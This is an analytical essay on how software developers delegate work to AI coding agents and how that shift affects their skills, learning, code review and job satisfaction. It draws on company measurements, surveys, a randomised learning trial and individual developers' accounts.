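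Anthropic also interviewed 53 of these employees, and some of their answers support each prediction. People kept high-level design and decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, but many called the boundary a "moving target" that they renegotiated as models improved. One compared Claude Code to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now used for the daily commute. Another was less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was, a reason unrelated to how well Claude would do it.

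Logs from Claude Code show some of this movement. Anthropic compared transcripts from February and August 2025 and found that the average longest run of actions without human input had grown from 9.8 to 21.2. Design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of use, although people said they kept these tasks for themselves. The two findings may be consistent, since a developer can ask for help with a plan and still make the decisions. The percentages are shares of use, so they don't show how much more planning Claude did in total.

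Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one case Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude presumably led that task, but a person still made the final decision.

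OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, excluding uncertain outcomes. The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), uses an updated method. It reports that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

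| Measure | Percentage of what | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey | An employee's own work | The employee could "fully delegate" it | 0–20% for more than half of employees, August 2025 |
| Anthropic's index | The company's AI research and development | Claude does most of a task, under supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI's success rate | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents | The agent finishes without human help | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October |

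These numbers measure different things, so they don't mean that delegation fell from as much as 20% in August 2025 to under 1% six months later and then rose to 46%. The survey recorded what people thought they could hand over, the index estimates what Claude did, and OpenAI's rate leaves out all the work that researchers never gave to an agent.

OpenAI's success rate can rise without any more delegation. In an invented example, a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks in March and it finishes two. By October the researcher has learned what the agent is good at and gives it only four, of which it again finishes two. The success rate has risen from 20% to 50%, but the agent is doing no more than before and the researcher has taken back six tasks. The rate can also fall while agents do more, if researchers respond to a better model by giving it harder work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds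 Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed what they assign. The choice of task matters a great deal, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Even an accurate figure for agents' share of all work can mislead, because agents add work that nobody did before. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose a developer does 40 hours' worth of work by hand and gives an agent another 10 hours' worth, or 20% of the total. If the developer then also gives it 30 hours' worth of small repairs that nobody had time for, the agent's share rises to 50%, but the developer still does the same work by hand as before.

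The change within each series is more informative than comparisons between them. An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain without better models, and it supports the prediction based on ability, at least for carrying out tasks. But the series cover AI researchers at companies that build the agents, so we can learn little from the levels about an ordinary software team.

Decisions about what to work on seem to have shifted less to agents. In September, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. That fraction is a weak measure of how much planning agents do, because OpenAI counted tokens and a plan is much shorter than the code that follows from it. The fraction would be small even if agents did half the planning.

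The researchers may be keeping these decisions because the models aren't good enough yet. People interviewed for OpenAI's November report criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI. That judgement is also improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. If models become clearly better than people at choosing research directions and people still insist on choosing them, that would be strong evidence for the second prediction.

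### More automatic approval, more interruption

Developers can also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience with it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an analysis of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking permission, but interrupted it more often too. These behaviors make more sense as two ways of controlling an agent than as signs of trust and distrust.

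Suppose two developers ask an agent for the date filter, and the agent takes 20 actions. The first developer approves each one. If the agent starts to use the customer's local time, this developer can refuse the next request and explain the rule about head-office time without interrupting the agent. The second developer has turned on automatic approval, so has to stop the agent while it is working to correct the same mistake. The second developer makes far fewer decisions but interrupts more. On the five-level autonomy scale, automatic approval moves the individual actions from level 3, where a person must approve, to level 4, where a person can veto.

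Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give agents longer and harder tasks, which have more chances to go wrong, or because they recognise mistakes sooner. The pattern also doesn't prove that practice changes how people work, because those who already liked to work this way may have used Claude Code more. If practice does change how they work, the boundary can move even when the model stays the same.

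Knowledge of the subject also affects how much people hand over at once. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the field, the more work Claude did per instruction. An expert can write an instruction that covers more and can tell whether the result is right, though the finding is still a little surprising if developers protect the work they are best at.

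### The spread of agents

Far more developers use agents than a year ago. In Stack Overflow surveys cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. The follow-up may have reached a different mix of people, but Anthropic also reports rapid growth, with the share of GitHub projects that show signs of coding agents more than doubling after late 2025. It also reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

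However, wider adoption can raise the average amount of delegated work without any existing user delegating more. If every agent user handed over a quarter of their work, an increase in the share of developers using agents from 31% to 59% would raise the average across all developers from about 8% to 15%. The new users would have moved their boundary, but perhaps only because their company had just bought the tool.

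Records of what people ask for are better evidence that users' limits have moved. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied use of OpenAI's Codex, whose active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, there was a nearly tenfold increase in the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Users needed to submit only one such task to be counted, and the agent may have failed at it. The fastest growth in users also came from outside software development, so the figures don't describe developers alone.

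People with access to a strong model don't all use it in the same way. In September Fortune (2026) reported that a few people inside OpenAI seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. That figure may overstate how quickly habits changed, because OpenAI's September count of such peaks included agents that other agents had started. If the October count did too, a single request could account for all four.

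### One developer's lists, fifteen months apart

Goedecke, who works at GitHub and spent a year on Copilot, has published two lists of what he uses models for. They come closer to the study described above than any of the company figures do, because he describes the same kinds of work before and after a large improvement in models and gives his reasons. In February 2025, *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer* named three tasks that he didn't give to models "(yet)": writing whole pull requests in code he knew well, finding out how things work in large codebases, and writing technical documents. About fifteen months later, he had handed over the first two.

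| Work | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pull requests in familiar code | By hand, with code completion | An agent makes the first attempt |
| Research in large codebases | No models | Agents, which are right almost every time |
| Finding bugs | A model as a last resort | An agent for every bug |
| Testing a change | Sometimes asked for a test script and ran it himself | An agent tests it and he reads the log, except for user interfaces |
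| Design records and other technical documents | By hand, with a model as proofreader | The same |

Better models explain most of the changes. In 2025 Goedecke was confident he could write better code than a model in areas he knew well. He relied on models more where he knew less, with a specialist to check the result. He gave a model only one try at a bug because it nearly always got confused. In 2026 he estimates that agents correctly diagnose 80% of issues on their own, but he still considers himself better at finding bugs. One difficult bug took about fourteen agent sessions, during which he collected logs and ruled out wrong theories, and he credits himself with finding it.

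He also used to correct agents while they worked, but now he usually waits until the end because they move too fast to follow and recover from most of their own mistakes. The experienced Claude Code users, however, interrupted more often, so supervision may not change with experience in the same way for everyone.

In 2025 he wrote documents himself because he thought he wrote more clearly than models did and he disliked ChatGPT's style. In 2026 he still thinks he has a better sense of what is worth communicating, but he also wants to signal, as with his pull request descriptions, that a person has thought about the content. A better model wouldn't change that second reason. He keeps user interface testing because it is fiddly and he doesn't trust agents to notice how a page looks and feels, so I expect him to hand it over to them once they can.

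Goedecke's lists fit the first prediction for technical work and the second for communication. They fit less well with the claim that developers would never hand over the craft, since few tasks are closer to the craft than writing code in a field one knows well. But he describes the core of his job as shipping projects, using his judgement and handling company politics, so he may never have identified much with writing code. A developer who identifies with it more might have kept more of it.

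He also still refuses to use code he hasn't carefully reviewed, although he is more lenient with tests. The survey by Ververs and colleagues took place after most of these improvements, and most agent users in it wanted a human to make the final decision too. Nobody asked the same people in 2025, so we can't tell whether this view has become less common.

### Pressure from employers

Developers may also delegate more because their employer expects it. The boundary would then move when a manager sets a new target or deadline, even if the model stayed the same. Developers might also hand over work that they would rather keep or that the model does badly.

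The evidence that the boundary moves as models improve is thin and mostly indirect. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that hiring managers there increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. Junior technical positions have also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. These changes give people who want such a job a good reason to learn how to direct agents.

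The amount of work that agents produce can itself put pressure on people to review less of it. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People responded by building tools to monitor the agents. An employee who wanted to read every line would have to run fewer agents and would probably produce less than colleagues. Wilmers and colleagues also found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so a manager could easily come to expect higher output from everyone.

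DX warns that developers may exaggerate their AI use to please their managers, so reported delegation can rise even if nobody changes how they work. Employers can also move the boundary back by requiring more review. After a series of outages, one company in Chen and Stratton's interviews required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. To separate the effects of employer pressure from those of model ability, researchers could compare teams that have the same model but different rules about using it.

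Pressure probably doesn't explain all of the movement, because some developers delegate when nobody requires it. Some turned down METR's second trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

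## Do developers lose skill or satisfaction when they stop writing code?

Developers who use agents write less code themselves. As a result, newcomers may learn less than earlier newcomers did, experienced developers may lose skill, and either group may stop enjoying the job. The evidence for these effects is very uneven. A randomised trial found that people learn less about an unfamiliar tool when they have a model's help, though the result covers only learning within the hour. The claim that experienced developers lose skill rests mostly on argument and anecdote. Satisfaction seems to depend on what a developer liked about the work before using agents.

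### Learning a new tool with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library none of them had tried before. A library is a package of ready-made code, and Trio is for programs that do several things at once, such as fetching one record while waiting for another. The researchers recruited the participants through a crowd-work website and paid each $150. All had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer, though Anthropic, where the study took place, describes the group as "mostly junior".

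Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone received written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the full solution if asked.

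Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on finding errors, working out what code does and explaining Trio's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, to avoid penalising syntax errors that a quick search would fix.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic. Both the paper and Anthropic's summary call this a 17% difference, but it is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower. The exact gap is a little uncertain, because the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

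Participants without AI did better at every level of coding experience, so the result applies to anyone learning something new, not only to beginners. However, only four participants had coded for three years or less.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but their explanation is plausible. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python shows a warning when a programmer forgets the keyword that makes the program wait for a result. People who had to resolve that warning themselves had practised something the quiz tested.

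### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
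| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand Trio averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%, so they accounted for the whole loss. The people who had the assistant do their debugging learned least, even though they took longest.

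Participants weren't assigned to these ways of working, so the results can't establish that asking questions protects learning. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or already know more about similar libraries, and they might have done well on the quiz however they worked. The groups are also very small, and two people are not enough to establish that generating code first and asking about it afterwards is the best method.

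Typing alone doesn't seem to help. Nine participants retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and they scored no better than those who pasted. Here too, the participants chose for themselves which method to use.

### What an hour can't show

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later. A developer who needed Trio again the next week might also catch up quickly. The participants didn't need Trio for their jobs, and the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible, which gave them a good reason to let the assistant write the code. Shen and Tamkin also didn't compare AI with help from a colleague, who can give away the answer just as easily.

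They expect coding agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their trial did, because an agent leaves the person even less to do. This is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't include an agent.

Researchers will probably struggle to run longer versions of this trial. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment site and check screen recordings, which was manageable for an hour-long trial but would be much harder over a year.

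In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts the main result and considers it obvious. He objects more to the finding on speed, because GPT-4o was an old model by then and half of the AI group spent time retyping its code. He calculates that without the retypers, the AI users were 25% faster.

He also points out that learning less from each task doesn't have to mean learning less overall. A developer who learned 75% as much from each task with AI would need to finish a third more tasks to learn the same amount. That increase is plausible, since the firms in Chen and Stratton's study opened 23% to 36% more pull requests after adopting agents. In the trial, though, saving two minutes out of 25 would leave time for only about 9% more tasks.

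The argument also holds only if the additional tasks teach something new. A developer who has an agent build ten date filters probably learns little from the tenth. Goedecke says he doesn't know whether doing more tasks makes up for learning less from each, and he suspects that nothing replaces working through a codebase slowly by hand.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains why companies' own data can't show how AI affects people's skills. Usage records show what people do with AI, but not whether they are getting better at doing the same tasks alone. Experiments can test that, but only in small groups and narrow settings. Fan claims only that current measurements can't tell us whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

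### Learning from colleagues

Developers also learn from each other, and code review used to be one of the main ways they did. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers at Microsoft how this had changed. Half said review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, while 28% disagreed. 62% said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee used to teach engineers through review comments and now feels like "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

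These answers come only from experienced reviewers, so they don't show how much the newest developers are learning. Review may also still help developers keep up with the codebase. When asked whether it had become less useful for this, 43% of reviewers agreed and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance.

Choudhuri and colleagues warn of a "severed pipeline". People build judgement by doing simple work first, and simple work is the easiest to automate. If agents take all of it, junior developers face hard problems without the practice that prepared their seniors, and they may not notice the gap in their skills until the AI fails. If a company also leaves training to a chatbot, newcomers may never form the relationships through which people pass on unwritten knowledge. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, similarly argues that companies that hire no juniors today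 will have no seniors in five to ten years.

As a remedy, Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that companies keep some entry-level work as practice, even if an agent could do it faster, and give AI the repetitive, well-defined work that teaches nothing. These recommendations conflict more than the researchers acknowledge, because the same task can be a chore for one person and a lesson for another. Testing the date filter with a sale at one minute to midnight teaches nothing to someone who has written fifty such tests, but it may teach a new developer that a day can end at different times in different places. A company would have to decide for each person which tasks to keep, which is hard to do with a general rule about tasks.

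Rieseberg (2026), in *Hunger beats tenure*, is more hopeful about juniors. As a hiring manager at Anthropic, he has watched junior engineers work with AI, and he thinks what people achieve now depends less on years spent learning particular frameworks and libraries. But he is describing what juniors can get done with AI, and the trial suggests this can be quite different from what they learn.

### Do people who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it?

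Experienced developers have already learned to code, so the question for them is whether they keep that skill once they stop. This matters even if they never write code again, because they still have to judge what agents produce. Ekrem (2026) argues that developers who stop writing code also get worse at reviewing it.

1. People keep a skill by practising it. Nobody disputes this about running or music.
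2. Directing others and judging the result is not the same practice. The guitarist John Scofield wouldn't stay as good if he only told other people what to play and listened to them. A writer who only gave feedback on other people's prose, most of it written by AI, would write worse and worse.
3. Developers who only instruct a model and read its output are in the same position as that guitarist and that writer.
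4. They still need to know how code works and what good code looks like, since code remains an important part of the software they are responsible for.
5. They should therefore keep writing code. Reviewing everything that Claude produces isn't enough, and Ekrem doubts that people really read it all.

Ekrem extends this to problem solving in general, arguing that a developer who gives every difficult problem to a model gets used to the idea that difficult things aren't worth trying, and so loses "learning, craft and joy".

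The comparisons in Botmonster Tech's *Stop writing code and you get worse at reviewing AI code* (2026) make it believable that people who stop writing code get worse at writing it, but they don't show that those people get worse at reviewing it. A guitarist who no longer plays might still hear a wrong note, and an editor doesn't have to be a novelist. The claim about reviewing also requires that people recognise mistakes partly because they have made them. The article argues that they do, and gives the example of developers who notice a loop that runs once too often because they have written that loop wrong themselves.

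The trial gives this premise a little support. The group that ran into more errors did better, and its advantage was largest in debugging but smallest in reading code, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The participants were also learning something for the first time, whereas a developer who caused an outage ten years ago may still remember the cause without having to repeat the mistake.

Botmonster Tech also retells two accounts from a Hacker News discussion of Ekrem's essay. A developer with 30 years' experience took a live coding interview after a year of building large systems with AI. The developer found it easy to discuss the algorithm and its trade-offs, but writing the code felt like walking through molasses. Another commenter became a team lead, lost touch with the codebase and began to comment on trivia in reviews. Their reviews became useful again only after they went back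 to writing code in that codebase.

These are second-hand anecdotes, but they point to different kinds of loss. The first developer had lost fluency in writing code but could still judge a design, which goes against Botmonster Tech's own claim that judging design fades fastest. The team lead describes losing knowledge of one codebase and may not have lost any general skill. Someone who hasn't touched the sales page for a year can forget the rule about head-office time and still read Python as well as ever. Ekrem's advice would help in both cases, but a developer who has only lost track of a codebase can probably recover much faster.

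Turnbull (2026), in *Why write code in 2026*, gives a reason to write code that applies even if developers' skills don't fade. AI generates the vast majority of his code, and he doesn't think people code better than agents. But he struggles to pay attention when he only reads and approves code, so he misses poor code. When he writes code himself, he sees which parts break easily and can clean them up or fix the tests, which also makes the next agent's work easier. If he is right, writing some of the code improves a developer's reviews within the same week.

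### Reading, design and the skills people may no longer need

Some developers reply that reading and understanding code is itself a skill. Latif and colleagues found in their sessions that people could understand a codebase they hadn't written if it followed conventions they knew. For example, if an agent always puts database queries in the same place and names them the same way, a developer can navigate its code. This works only if the agent follows the convention, so they suggest that tools should mark the parts of a change that don't. In the date filter, the two boxes might follow the usual pattern for a page, while a developer would need to read the rule for counting days carefully.

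They also found that working well with AI was a separate skill, which seniority didn't reliably predict. One participant's employer already judges applicants partly on the quality of their prompts. If working with AI is a separate skill, developers who stop writing code are practising that skill while they lose practice at coding. But being good at prompting doesn't make someone able to recognise a wrong answer.

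Other developers say that some old skills no longer matter much. Rieseberg stopped giving candidates coding interviews in October 2026. He writes that short coding tests used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams. They no longer are, he says, because Claude is better at them and his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of their scores. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but he also has a stake in hiring well. His experience is decent evidence that speed at small coding problems matters less there, but weak evidence about whether those colleagues could do without the understanding that years of coding gave them.

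Two years before writing *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) advised developers to review every line of generated code. He now thinks that every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that agents can do part of the reviewing. A team that works this way depends less on its members' ability to spot errors in code. The person who decides whether to ship must still know what could go wrong and what evidence would rule it out. Nobody in this debate has shown how long people keep that ability without building things themselves.

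### Studies that follow developers over time

To find out whether experienced developers lose skill, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly. Two studies from 2026 follow professionals over time, but neither tests their skill. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 developers and surveyed 62 professionals. Developers who used AI wrote much more code and deleted much more. The deletions don't show whether their skill changed, because a developer might delete more code after becoming either careless or stricter.

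*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers and asked how they divided their attention between tasks and how they experienced the tools. They reported a modest shift in focus towards checking over the study period. This fits the premise that developers now get less practice at writing code and more at checking it, but self-reported attention can't show whether they have become better or worse at either.

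*Vibe Coding* says that at least three empirical studies support the idea that skills decline with AI use, but the evidence it describes doesn't compare developers' skills before and after they stopped writing code. One of the studies, a survey of 319 knowledge workers, found that people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. That could mean that trusting AI makes people think less critically, or that people who think less critically trust it more. The review also quotes Anthropic's report on the Trio trial, which tested how well people learned something new.

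The worry about losing skill is still worth taking seriously, because Kaber and Endsley described the same loss in people who only watch a machine work. Developers who read diffs and correct agents stay more involved than that, but we don't yet know how much this protects them.

### Which parts of the job people want

Developers can keep all their skills and still dislike the job. *Time Warp* (2025), a Microsoft study, compared developers' ideal working weeks with their actual ones, which gives some idea of the changes they would welcome. Choudhuri and colleagues report that developers were especially keen to spend less time on documentation and on setting up their working environment. Houck's figure of 7% for the ideal share of time spent on code review, less than three hours of a 40-hour week, also comes from *Time Warp*.

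Agents can therefore bring a developer's week closer to the ideal in one way and push it further away in another. If an agent saves a developer three hours of documentation and set-up a week but adds three hours of review, the developer works the same number of hours and has exchanged one kind of work they wanted less of for another. Someone who hated set-up more than review may be happier, but many reviewers at Microsoft now find review more draining than they used to.

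The Trio trial also asked about enjoyment, and both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks. Only a quarter of participants left written comments. In these, some people who worked without AI called the tasks fun, while people who used AI wished they had paid more attention and mentioned feeling "lazy" and having gaps in their understanding. An hour with a new library can't show how someone would feel after a year of working this way, but the comments suggest that people sometimes notice they are learning less and are bothered by it.

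### Two developers who stopped writing most of their code

Nakazawa, in *Modern Engineering Values*, is delighted to have stopped writing code by hand. He says agents now write code as good as his or better, in minutes instead of weeks. He had written a game, Athena Crisis, himself before AI, but had no time for it. He then set an agent to look for bugs in it, and the agent fixed 70 while he worked on other projects. In one month he made more than twice as many commits as in the same month a year earlier. He calls the work more intense and "addictive".

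He says he still reviews all the code, though he admits to shipping some less critical code without studying it closely. He now reviews code written by people more closely than code written by agents. His bottleneck is now using his judgement rather than writing code. Even so, he sometimes feels he only carries information from one agent session to the next.

Turnbull works in a similar way but is less content. When he only reads and approves code, he doesn't feel that it is his. He calls this being a "reverse centaur", a borrowed term for a person who serves as the machine's assistant. He wants to experience the code himself from time to time, and encourages others to do the same. He doesn't want the agents gone, so his regret is narrower than Ekrem's over the loss of craft and joy.

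Both men value a sense of ownership. Nakazawa gets it from knowing a product well and deciding where it should go, and he makes those decisions himself because many of the projects he lists are his own. Turnbull gets at least part of it from working in the code. A developer like Nakazawa therefore loses little when an agent writes the code, while one like Turnbull loses something that even a better model can't replace. Someone who neither writes the code nor decides what to build would have the least reason to enjoy working with an agent, and many employees are closer to that position than Nakazawa is.

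### When a craft is only what AI can't do yet

Choudhuri and colleagues end their paper by listing ways the work could go wrong. Several concern what developers take professional pride in.

| Warning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Shrinking fence | Developers define their craft as the work AI can't do yet, and each new model takes some of it away |
| Hollow orchestrator | The job title remains, but the person can no longer follow the work they approve |
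| Expertise commoditization | AI does the underlying work, so anyone can direct it and the developer's knowledge is no longer scarce |
| Thought homogenization | Developers start from the same AI suggestions, so they come to think alike and disagree less |
| Throughput stampede | Targets count only the volume of work, so developers in a hurry hand over the chores and the skill-building work alike |

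Goedecke's two lists show how quickly the work a developer keeps for themselves can shrink. He doesn't seem to mind that agents now make the first attempt at all his changes, but a developer whose pride depended on writing better code than a model would have had to find another source of pride within about fifteen months.

The paper's remedy is to define the core of the job by the judgement it requires, and write that into job descriptions and promotion criteria. Developers would then take pride in meeting a standard rather than in being ahead of a machine. This is better than defending a list of tasks, but models' judgement is improving too, so they could eventually take over this part of the job as well. Choudhuri and colleagues reply that a standard that others recognise keeps its value even when the ability to meet it becomes common. That may be true of self-respect, but it is less convincing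 about pay, since employers pay more for scarce skills, as the paper's own warning about expertise implies.

Developers can write code for enjoyment without being better at it than the model, but someone has to pay for their time. Goedecke argues that companies pay engineers to deliver working software. Engineers also used to get better at the job just by doing it, which he considers a bonus.

The warnings come from theories of work and motivation, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone's job had become hollow. The throughput warning best matches what developers describe elsewhere. Interviewees in Newman and colleagues' study complained of targets for the number of merged changes and of leaders who don't count the time review takes.

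### Ways to keep in practice

Ekrem simply advises developers to keep writing code. Few can write everything by hand and still keep up with colleagues who use agents, so others suggest which parts to write. Botmonster Tech recommends the riskiest 10%. For the date filter, the developer would write the lines that decide where a day begins, and an agent would build the boxes. The developer practises on the part that needs the most thought, and knows it well when something breaks. But a developer who is out of practice may make more mistakes there than the agent would, so the code still needs careful tests and a reviewer.

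Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, suggests that developers think through a problem before giving it to the agent, forming a hypothesis about the solution and predicting what might fail. Afterwards, they would read the diff and ask why the agent did it that way. A developer working on the date filter might write down that the end date is likely to cause trouble, then check whether the agent dealt with it. If the agent handled something the developer hadn't thought of, the developer learns to look for it next time. This takes a few minutes, much less time than writing the code. Osmani also suggests still working through a problem entirely by hand now and then.

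Osmani also points out that a developer can finish a task without learning from it. Nakazawa, for instance, shipped features in Rust, a programming language he says he doesn't know. That is fine if he only needed the features. A developer who wants to learn has to ask for it, for example by telling the agent to explain each step as it builds. Some tools have a setting for this, such as Study Mode in ChatGPT and Learning mode in Claude Code.

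Goedecke wonders whether engineers will have to study their codebases separately from their work, the way doctors take courses to stay up to date. Latif and colleagues also want companies to teach the newer skills of prompting and checking model output when people join, instead of hoping that new hires pick them up.

Much of this is sensible, but the sources offer very different support for it.

| Practice | Support |
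|---|---|
| Learning a new library without AI | Randomised trial: better quiz scores straight afterwards |
| Asking the assistant about concepts or for explanations | Better scores in the same trial, but among people who chose to do it |
| Retyping generated code | No better than pasting in the same trial, again by choice |
| Forming a hypothesis and predicting failures first | Osmani's experience |
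| Writing the riskiest parts by hand | Botmonster Tech's advice, based on developers' accounts |
| Setting aside time to study the codebase | Goedecke's suggestion, by comparison with doctors |
| Keeping some entry-level work as practice | Choudhuri and colleagues' recommendation, based on theory |

The trial supports the first of these practices only for learning something new. It doesn't show that an experienced developer who writes some code by hand every week stays better at reviewing than one who doesn't.

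Most of the practices also take time that an employer would have to allow. Goedecke mentions 20% of working hours, or one day a week, as a possible amount of study. A developer who spent Fridays reading old code would finish fewer tasks than colleagues who spent them running agents, and a manager who counts merged pull requests would see only the lower output.
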